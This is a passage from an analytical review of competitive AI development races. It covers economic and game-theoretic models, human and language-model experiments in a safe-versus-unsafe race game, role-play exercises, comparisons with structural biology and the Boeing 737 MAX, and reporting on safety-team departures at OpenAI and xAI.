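Transparency does not always help, though. *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies firms that can stop but never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain.

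The outcome also depends on trust, since a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms could either stop at once or race forever, and somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Even faster detection removes this problem.

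*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries. Without monitoring, each government does better by advancing, whatever the other does. A government may lose less from a breach that is discovered later, so deterrence requires more monitoring when discovery comes later.

### What makes labs race so fast

Gan's model of AI companies separates the contest for the prize from the hazard externality (the risk each lab imposes on others) as reasons for racing. Three labs each devote a fixed share of their computing power to capability research throughout a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Because the labs cannot change their shares during this period, they cannot threaten or punish each other. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower lab has more of it when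 it reaches each dangerous level of capability, but also spends longer at that level.

Gan calls the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month". A lab accepts the delay only if this value makes up for what the lab loses by waiting.

- An industry that sets one pace for everyone loses only a month's delay in its profits, so it accepts any delay that cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points per month.
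- A lab deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard its research adds, because the other two labs bear the rest. It therefore requires three times as much, or 0.75 points.
- A lab that also fears losing the prize requires another 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3. In the calibration, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

Racing labs use 50% of their computing power for capability research, finish the takeoff period in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all follow the common rule that is best for them jointly, they use 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% chance. Progress continues even at that share because the labs' total computing power doubles every six months.

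These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed the 50% research share, then worked out how strong the contest must be for labs to settle on it. The model therefore shows only how strong the contest would have to be to explain racing at that speed, given how little of it impatience and the hazard externality together explain.

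The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on whether Gan removes the contest before or after the hazard externality. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first cuts the chance to 33%, and removing the contest afterward closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard weighs every benefit of speed, including the prize, three times as heavily against it.

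| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 6% | 4% |
| How much of the gap the contest explains if Gan removes it first | 91% | 69% |
| How much it explains if he removes the externality first | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

In the lower-risk case, the externality accounts for more than half of the gap on average. The best remedy may therefore depend on how dangerous the race is. Sharing profits would weaken the contest, while holding each lab responsible for all the hazard it creates would remove the externality.

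### One careful lab, audits and open research

In Gan's scenario, a lab that adopts the common rule's pace alone achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that the rule would bring if it bound everyone. Its two rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. When one of three labs takes a smaller step, its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up.

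In Gan's model, going from two racing labs to four raises the share of computing power spent on capability research from 11% to 95%, and the risk from 53% to 81%. Each new lab brings its own resources, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues split a fixed pool among the labs. Gan assumes, however, that the total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

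Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026 and which provides for safety audits but no speed limits. He assumes that audits raise the share of computing power each lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%. In the model, racing labs put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be 4%. Audits that worked this well would still be valuable, since they would reduce the risk by more than one lab can by slowing down alone. But they would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much from speed as before.

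In the model, open research removes both causes of the race. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, there is no lead to compete for. Each lab's work also advances the whole industry, so each lab bears the full hazard of its own research relative to what it gains. The labs then choose the same pace as they would under the common rule.

In practice, labs that release open-source work publish late and keep some of it private, so some competition remains, and foreign rivals can use the findings too. The model also covers only the danger of AI escaping human control, not the danger that published research might help terrorists or criminals.

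The calibration fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes labs settle on a 50% research share. The danger is so concentrated that a lab would do better either to rush through it at full speed or to almost stop. When Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, labs in a takeoff of 9 or 12 months still race at the maximum possible share.

The calibration also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, because labs would then exceed the 50% share even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, but argues that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. In the model, a lab whose leaders still put the risk that low would race even without a prize.

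The calibration also fails if the risk would still be above about 49% after a one-year pause for safety research at the start of the takeoff. It fails too if more than about 79% of the hazard comes from having powerful models in use rather than from training stronger ones.

### Near and distant finishing lines

Managers may copy whatever has worked for others instead of calculating the best response. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this with evolutionary game theory, in which the strategies that earn the most spread through a population. Developers complete a number of rounds to win a large prize and earn a smaller income in each round. Reckless developers skip safety work and move s times as fast as careful ones, but with probability p they lose everything they have earned. Conditionally careful developers start carefully and then copy their rival's last move.

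When the finish line is near, the prize matters far more than income earned along the way. Two careful developers share the prize. Two reckless ones also share it and get it s times sooner, but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Both developers are therefore better off if both are careful, provided p is above 1 − 1/s. But a careful developer gets none of the prize against a reckless one, so carefulness spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

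If recklessness makes a developer 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers would be better off if they were all careful, but imitation makes them reckless. Being careful only as long as rivals are does not help, because a developer that reacts after the first round is already behind.

When the finish line is far off, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and an early setback does little harm. Developers who take precautions as long as their rivals do can then keep recklessness in check, even if outsiders rarely catch unsafe developers. In an earlier version of the work, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) add that advertising human-level AI as imminent might speed up the race and weaken precautions.

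The central assumption is that a disaster hurts only the reckless developer. Han and colleagues report that their results still hold when the competitors share the damage. However, they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. They conclude that regulators should sometimes tolerate or even encourage risk-taking, for instance when p is below 33% in a short race. That advice might not hold if a disaster also hurt the public.

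In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated competition among populations of 100 to about 1,000 developers. They found that recklessness spreads less when a few developers compete with many others while most compete with only a few. This gives little reason to expect less recklessness among the leading labs, because they are a handful of companies that all compete directly with one another.

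### Waiting to learn

A developer that waits may learn how to use the same technology more safely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models rival states that choose between deploying a technology now and waiting to understand it better. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. Below the top level, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build or, if it knows enough, a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but a higher risk of disaster. A state at the top level can deploy the technology without danger.

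In this model, making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, both states can hold back, and they use only the weaker version if they draw level before reaching the most powerful one. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version immediately. Reducing the risk per use from just above 20% to just below 17% therefore raises the overall danger, although a large enough reduction lowers it. Gan found a milder form of this effect. When safety research became more productive in his scenario, labs raced faster, which cancelled 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

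Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A state that is behind but still has a reasonable chance of winning may gamble on a technology it barely understands, especially if it hates losing. If it caught up, it could get the same performance at less risk. When the weaker state minds losing less or has little chance of winning, it waits, and a close race is then more dangerous than one with a clear leader. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a small lead is always more dangerous than a large one when everyone knows everyone's capability. A lab a few months behind the leaders is probably more like the state with a reasonable chance of winning than the one with little chance.

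The results depend on knowledge growing at a fixed rate while a state waits. This is questionable for AI labs, since a lab that has cut its safety staff learns less from a delay. The model also assumes that a disaster is worse than losing and that the technology eventually becomes perfectly safe. When Stafford and colleagues dropped the last assumption, the results were largely similar.

### Deploying before a rival does

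*Cooperating against Catastrophe* implies that a greater danger can lead firms to slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion for a race that is about to end. Suppose deploying an advanced AI costs 10 and the AI has an 80% chance of staying under control. A controlled AI is worth 30 to the player who deploys first and nothing to the other, while losing control causes a catastrophe in which each player loses 100. Deploying first has an expected payoff of −6, compared with −20 for letting the rival deploy first. A player will therefore deploy even though it expects a loss.

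If a catastrophe costs 1,000 instead, the payoffs are −186 for going first and −200 for waiting, so going first is still better by 14. The paper calls the range of cases in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". This region grows with the size of the catastrophe, because a worse catastrophe makes more deployments unprofitable but doesn't make any player more willing to wait.

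A player that considers itself safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks the rival's AI has only a 70% chance of staying under control, the advantage of going first rises by 10 when the loss from a catastrophe is 100, and by 100 when the loss is 1,000. The paper calls this increase the "saviour premium". A lab founded to be more careful than its competitors could therefore have the strongest incentive to deploy early, particularly if its leaders are very afraid of AI.

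This conclusion holds only if the rival deploys regardless of what the player does. If the player's waiting led the rival to wait as well, waiting would reduce the chance of catastrophe, and the size of the catastrophe would again affect the player's decision. The model also assumes that the winner takes nearly all the value. If the second player received 30% of the value in the example, both players would slightly prefer to go second.

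### Which conditions apply to the leading labs

Under some conditions in all of these models, competitors take more risk than would be best for them jointly, partly because being ahead is an advantage. The models differ most on whether fear of a catastrophe restrains anyone. It can restrain labs that expect to see and respond to one another's moves over a long period, but it no longer restrains a lab that believes a rival is about to take a decisive lead whatever the lab does. The same companies could therefore restrain one another for years and then stop when they believe the race is nearly over.

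The models cover how fast labs move more than whether they keep their safety teams. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety progress does not depend on the firms. Gan fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety because the labs in his model earn nothing from serving customers and, if they could choose, would move the computing power used for customers into safety. Han and colleagues let developers skip safety work, but only to move faster. In any of these models, a lab would have little reason to disband a safety team that barely slowed it down.

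To tell which conditions apply to the industry, researchers would need to know

- how fast safety work advances compared with capabilities at full speed;
- how likely labs' leaders think a disaster is if capabilities get ahead of safety;
- how much profit a lab loses when a rival releases a better model;
- how long a lab can use a stronger model internally before its rivals find out; and
- whether the leaders expect a final winner, and how soon.

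Sales data could help measure the third quantity, and outside evaluators with access to internal records could measure the fourth. The actual chance of a catastrophe is much harder to measure, but labs act on their own beliefs about it, which are at least partly visible. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed.

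If both men meant it, their companies are probably not in the region where only racing is stable, since firms there that care only about profit would rather all race than all pace. The companies were still racing, which suggests they are in the middle region, where both outcomes are possible and better information about rivals could determine which one occurs. But a lab that preferred to race could have given the same answer, because it gives up nothing by supporting a pause while nobody can arrange one.

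## Experiments with people and AI models, and comparisons with other races

The race models assume that competitors weigh their chances in a particular way. Researchers can check this by paying people to play such a race, or by looking at fields where professionals already compete to be first and someone has measured the quality of their work.

### A paid race between strangers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After dropouts, timeouts and failed comprehension tests, 340 finished. Their average age was about 28, and just over half were South African or Polish.

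The researchers paired the participants at random, and each participant played a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward. When it ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

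Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Here is a short race with a maximum risk of 60%:

| Round | A's choice | B's choice | A's points | B's points | A's distance | B's distance |
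|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

If the race ends here, A wins by half a step. A chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so its chance of a setback is 36%. It has 108.4 points at stake and would keep about 69 on average. B is certain to keep its 6.6 points, although it chose Unsafe twice. If B had also chosen Unsafe in the last round, the two would have tied, and each could have expected about 37 points.

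Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han published two main predictions, that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%. Before the race, players had picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

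The researchers added the 10% version after seeing the early results, and its players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The difference is modest and may partly reflect who played. About 69% of the players in that version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. The difference is not statistically significant in analyses that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

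The payoffs suggest why the maximum risk mattered so little. The table gives expected points for an average race of nine rounds.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two players who always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Each of two players who always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| A player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |

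A player can take the whole prize from a careful rival with one Unsafe choice, which adds little risk because the chance of a setback depends on the share of Unsafe choices. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% lowers the value of this move only from 103 points to 99. At a maximum of 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so the game is not a race to the bottom.

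### Copying a rival and falling behind

The findings that have drawn most attention come from analyses Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. The clearest is that players tended to copy their rivals. If a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In the planned analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only about a third higher, a result just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless anyway.

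The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Reckless players also move faster, so they are more likely to be ahead, which makes the effect of position hard to isolate.

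If the effect is real, it supports the prediction by Stafford and colleagues that a competitor who is behind but still has a chance may gamble, and it is a reason to watch companies such as xAI that trail the leading labs. But every pair competed under the same rules, and nobody played without a rival. The experiment therefore shows how people behave within a race, but not whether competition made them less careful. Some players may have chosen Unsafe only because it earned more points each round.

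### The same race with AI models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the game in two-company races against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. People had chosen it 56% of the time. Three Gemini models chose it more often than people had, at 73% to 83%.

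The models' strategies differed more than these averages show. GPT-5-nano was careful at every level of risk. Gemini 3 Flash always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10%, but did so only 54% of the time at 90%. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at 10% and almost never at 90%, and its average of 33% implies that it was nearly always careful at 60% too. This is the better joint policy for two copies of the same model, because they earn slightly more at 10% if both are reckless and far more at the higher risks if both are careful. Claude Opus 5 played only against its own copy, so it never faced a rival that exploited its caution.

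People varied much more. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, people's races included all eleven, while those by Claude Opus 5 included only two. Rival companies that took advice from the same model might therefore make the same choice at the same time. This could help them hold back together if the model's advice were cautious, or lead them all to cut safety if it were not.

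The wording of a model's instructions affected its choices more than the rules of the game did. Pham and colleagues told models that the executive they represented had one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the seven models that received all six descriptions, two of which were not in the main comparison. People's attitude to risk, measured by their choice of gamble, was almost unrelated to how they played. An executive who already wanted to hurry could probably get a model to recommend hurrying, so the model's advice would be a poor independent check on the decision.

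The study gives much less evidence about whether models understand such a race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension thoroughly only in Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much smaller model. It was correct 97% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22% when updating the state of the race and 17% when calculating expected payoffs. Presenting the same game with a different story raised its share of Unsafe choices from zero to about a third. Larger models may do better, but most of the seven models are small, cheap versions. The labels "Safe" and "Unsafe" may also have influenced models trained to avoid harm, and a real proposal to shorten testing would seldom carry such a label.

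Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played races among three, four or five companies.

| Share of Unsafe choices | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as companies joined, but this does not settle whether more labs mean more danger. In each round, the game divides 4 points among the companies in proportion to their speed, then deducts 1 point from each careful company for its precautions. Two careful companies earn 1 point each, while five careful companies each lose 0.2. Adding companies leaves careful ones with fewer points as well as more rivals, so the results cannot separate the two effects.

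GPT-5-nano's choices varied with its position in the race. It chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When instructed to be bold, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading, probably because the companies that had already been reckless were now in front. Without those instructions, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 84% to 87% of the time, whatever its position.

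### Role-playing exercises with experts

Role-playing exercises can use players who know more about AI companies than participants in an online game might, and can allow moves that a simple game leaves out, such as theft, lobbying and treaties. In Intelligence Rising, two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team invents up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to fund, without seeing the others' choices. Teams may keep some of their moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. The game usually builds towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

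*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns that recurred across 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. At least 39 of the games included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance, and AI companies arranged four of the games.

When all research was public, the company teams almost always began to race. In Gan's model, immediate publication removes the lead that companies compete for, but in the game companies could still hire away one another's researchers and try to make the next advance first. They spent time persuading governments that safety mattered, but put most of their own research into capabilities. Near the end they hurried to complete the missing safety work or tried to get governments to pay for it. A few games produced agreements to slow down or develop the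 most advanced AI jointly, but teams often broke them. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

No team in any of the 43 games delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost all of them. Players had no customers to lose and the game ended after the final turn, so they had little to gain by waiting. Real companies sometimes wait, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, though that model was far less powerful than the AI at the end of the game.

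None of the 43 games produced a delay, but this does not show that a real delay is very unlikely, because the games were not independent. The same rules and much the same group of people shaped them all. The designers made AI progress faster than they expected it to be, and they set up the game so that companies would outrun governments that did not act early. The three facilitators who ran the games also helped design the exercise and write the paper. They filled in written reports for only 17 games, so much of the account rests on memory. Many players came from groups already interested in AI risk, and dice decided some of the most important events. The exercises are better for finding possibilities that the formal models miss, such as a company persuading a government to pay for its safety work, than for estimating how often they would happen.

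### Scientists racing to publish

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether competition lowers the quality of research, using records from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where structural biologists deposit the three-dimensional shapes of proteins they have worked out. The first team to publish a structure gets more credit than the second. The archive records objective measures of each structure's quality, such as the resolution of the data.

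The researchers estimated how important each project would have seemed at the start by predicting its citations from what scientists already knew about the protein. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The higher-ranked projects were about 60% more likely to involve a race between teams, and scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner. Their quality was also 0.7 standard deviations lower, a considerable difference. The same pattern appeared within individual scientists' own work, so it was not simply due to careless scientists choosing popular topics.

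Important proteins might also be harder to study, but adjusting for their size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only about 10%. Hill and Stein also compared other scientists with structural-genomics consortia, which receive public money to map a wide variety of proteins and whose scientists have less reason to publish first. Only 19% of the consortia's structures had an accompanying publication, against 83% for other scientists. The two groups produced work of similar quality on unimportant proteins, but on promising ones the consortia took slightly longer than usual while the other scientists hurried.

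Comparing the two groups, Hill and Stein estimate that competition made scientists finish promising structures more than four months sooner and lowered the structures' quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They consider this estimate conservative because the consortia may also care somewhat about being first. To calculate it, they assume that any hidden difficulty of promising proteins affects both groups equally. In a survey experiment that supports their explanation, scientists in several fields worked faster and made fewer quality checks when they thought a project was very competitive.

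This is stronger evidence than the online race that competition causes people to cut corners, because the comparison group does similar work under less pressure. Competition seems to have had this effect even though the prize was not enormous. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) reports that teams that lost such a race received 21% fewer citations, so coming second still brought most of the credit. A lab that expects the winner to gain much more than the runner-up might feel greater pressure, but it would also have more to lose from a faulty model.

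The competing biologists still checked their work, but they did somewhat less of it and published sooner, which is closer to a lab shortening its tests than to one disbanding its safety team. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by studying the same proteins again. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeat experiments have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion under wider assumptions. An AI lab can similarly correct many faults in its next model, but not an irreversible catastrophe.

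### Aircraft makers

Commercial aviation is a closer comparison in one respect, because its failures kill people outside the company. Boeing and Airbus have competed for decades, yet flying has become very safe. Regulators must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, investigators publish the causes of crashes, and airlines and victims' families can sue. A manufacturer therefore has strong reasons not to skimp on safety, much like the drug companies that Askell and colleagues describe.

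These restraints failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing launched it in 2011, after Airbus had won large orders for its more fuel-efficient A320neo. The MAX's new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and left the software out of the pilots' manual. Faulty readings activated the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. The US regulator had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees.

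The Boeing 737 MAX case is evidence that competition can erode safety even where a company faces lawsuits, regulation and intense public attention. Those restraints still forced a correction. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States, and Boeing paid $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. In most countries, an AI company can release a model without a certificate like the one an aircraft needs. If the company has published the model's weights, regulators cannot withdraw the copies that others have downloaded.

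### How closely these races resemble AI development

| | Main competitors | What the winner gains | Who suffers from a failure | Who can check the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online race | Two players | £2 | The winner alone | The rival, after each round |
| Intelligence Rising | Four teams | Success in a game | Nobody outside the game | The facilitator |
| Structural biology | Teams studying the same protein | More citations | Mostly later researchers | Reviewers and users of the archive |
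| Large airliners | Two manufacturers | Years of aircraft orders | Passengers, then the manufacturer | Regulators, investigators and courts |
| Leading AI labs | A few companies | Sales and perhaps a lasting lead | Users, the public and possibly everyone | Mostly the labs, with some outside testers |

The number of leading AI labs is fairly similar to the number of competitors in the online race and in aviation, but the labs have different information about their rivals. Players in the online race saw every Unsafe choice immediately, so they could copy it or punish it in the next round. Labs usually learn of a rival's shortened tests late, if at all, and may respond instead to rumours or to the release date. Structural biologists also work without seeing one another's progress, and fear of an unseen rival was enough to make them hurry.

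Public scrutiny could make a lab more careful than the anonymous players, who had no reputation to protect and might never meet their rival again. Scrutiny works best when outsiders can recognise poor safety work before it causes harm or soon after. Investigators could trace two similar crashes to one piece of software, but a lab's failure to find a rare but dangerous capability might leave no sign until someone used it.

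Liability in the experiment is also hard to compare with liability in the real world. In the online race, a reckless winner bears the full loss from a setback, as it would under full legal liability, and players still chose Unsafe more than half the time. But they could lose a few pounds at most. An executive who risked a company, a prison sentence or many lives might behave very differently, and the experiment can't be used to estimate how differently.

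Neither the online race nor the study of structural biology includes a disaster that harms the winner and the losers alike, which is the case where the models' predictions differ most. A version of the online race in which one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings could test whether a shared danger makes competitors more careful. Adding players who worked towards the same goal without a rival would also show how much of the competitors' recklessness came from competition.

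## What labs have done with safety teams, testing time and release documents

Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI disbanded three teams concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and most of the people known to have led safety work at xAI left the company. OpenAI also gave its testers less time, and several labs released models before publishing any safety results. Competition may have contributed to all of these changes, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

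### Three disbanded teams at OpenAI

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. It said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over alignment, but in August he left for Anthropic, which Leike had already joined.

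Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. This is better evidence of a trade-off than Leike's complaint about "shiny products", because a chip running a safety experiment cannot serve customers at the same time. But neither shows whether competition was the reason for the trade-off.

In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. It moved the team's economic researchers under its chief economist and spread the others across the company. The team's head, Miles Brundage, resigned, saying he wanted to publish more freely and work outside the industry. He wrote that no frontier lab was ready for AGI. He had helped write the 2019 paper on how competition could erode safety, but he did not blame competition for the end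 of his team.

In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that OpenAI had broken up another group, the mission alignment team, and moved its seven employees to other teams. The group's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and said its research was "wrapping up", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. OpenAI called the change routine but did not say which teams the staff had joined, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*.

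Accounts differ on what OpenAI's mission alignment team did. Platformer describes its job as promoting OpenAI's mission, while Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes a company description about keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". If the team mostly explained the mission to staff and the public, closing it changed little about how OpenAI tests its models.

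Employees who move to another team may continue the same work, but they lose a manager whose main job is to defend it and a budget that others cannot easily take. Others leave the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term risks of AGI and that only about 16 remained. OpenAI has reorganised and probably weakened some of this work, but it still has several safety teams.

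### The departures from xAI

xAI did build a safety team, so it is not a case of a lab that never had one. Norman Mu, who led the team, wrote when he left that it had produced the company's first risk management framework, its first model cards (xAI's name for system cards, the safety and performance reports that accompany models) and several rounds of safety training. Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behaviour, left the same winter. On 10 February 2026, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety, announced that he was leaving too, according to Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*.

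People without safety roles were also leaving. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* that half of the twelve co-founders had gone by the time Ba left, and that only two remained in mid-March. Wayt, in *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who had left since SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February. The departures of safety staff therefore do not show that managers singled them out, but a small team can disappear when many people leave a company and nobody replaces the team's members.

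Two former xAI employees told The Verge that safety had almost ceased to exist at the company. *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (2026), published by The Verge, quotes one calling safety a "dead org". Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company’s Carelessness* quotes the other saying there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Both were anonymous and had left unhappy, and it is hard to believe that xAI did no safety work at all, because it published safety tests before and after they spoke. Their account of a team that had lost its people and influence is more credible because it matches the public departures.

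Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety". According to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site, he argued that Tesla and SpaceX make the safest cars and rockets without large, independent safety departments, and that such departments are often "fake" and exist to reassure outsiders. His criticism has some merit, since a safety team that cannot delay a release may accomplish little. But regulators can order a car recall or refuse a rocket launch licence, and AI models face few such checks. An engineer responsible for both safety and a deadline also has a reason to neglect whichever is less visible to others.

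Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024, sued the company in June 2026. He alleges that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. Kim claims that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba flouted Musk's directives, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). One of The Verge's sources gave a conflicting account, saying that Musk himself was pushing for a more "unhinged" model because he saw safety as a form of censorship.

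The accounts may describe different periods and different dangers. Kim left months before the other two and was worried about weapons. The other two spoke after Grok users had flooded Musk's social network, X, with sexualised images of real people. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that Kim told the New York City Council in October 2026 that his boss had dismissed safety work as useless because AI would "kill us all anyway". Kim has first-hand knowledge, but he also has an interest in the story, because he is seeking damages and now runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on these risks. A SpaceX manager at the same hearing said she did not know about his dismissal.

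### What xAI has rebuilt

In March 2026, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from its foundations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). He meant the whole company, but xAI continued to publish safety work during the rebuilding. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, reports tests for malicious use, loss of control, and knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. A revised safety framework took effect on 30 June.

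xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) contains many safety results. When testers used jailbreaks on requests the model should refuse, for example, it complied with 0.73% of them. But xAI states that the document's "primary purpose" is to detail capabilities, and two of its choices raise doubts about how it interprets its results.

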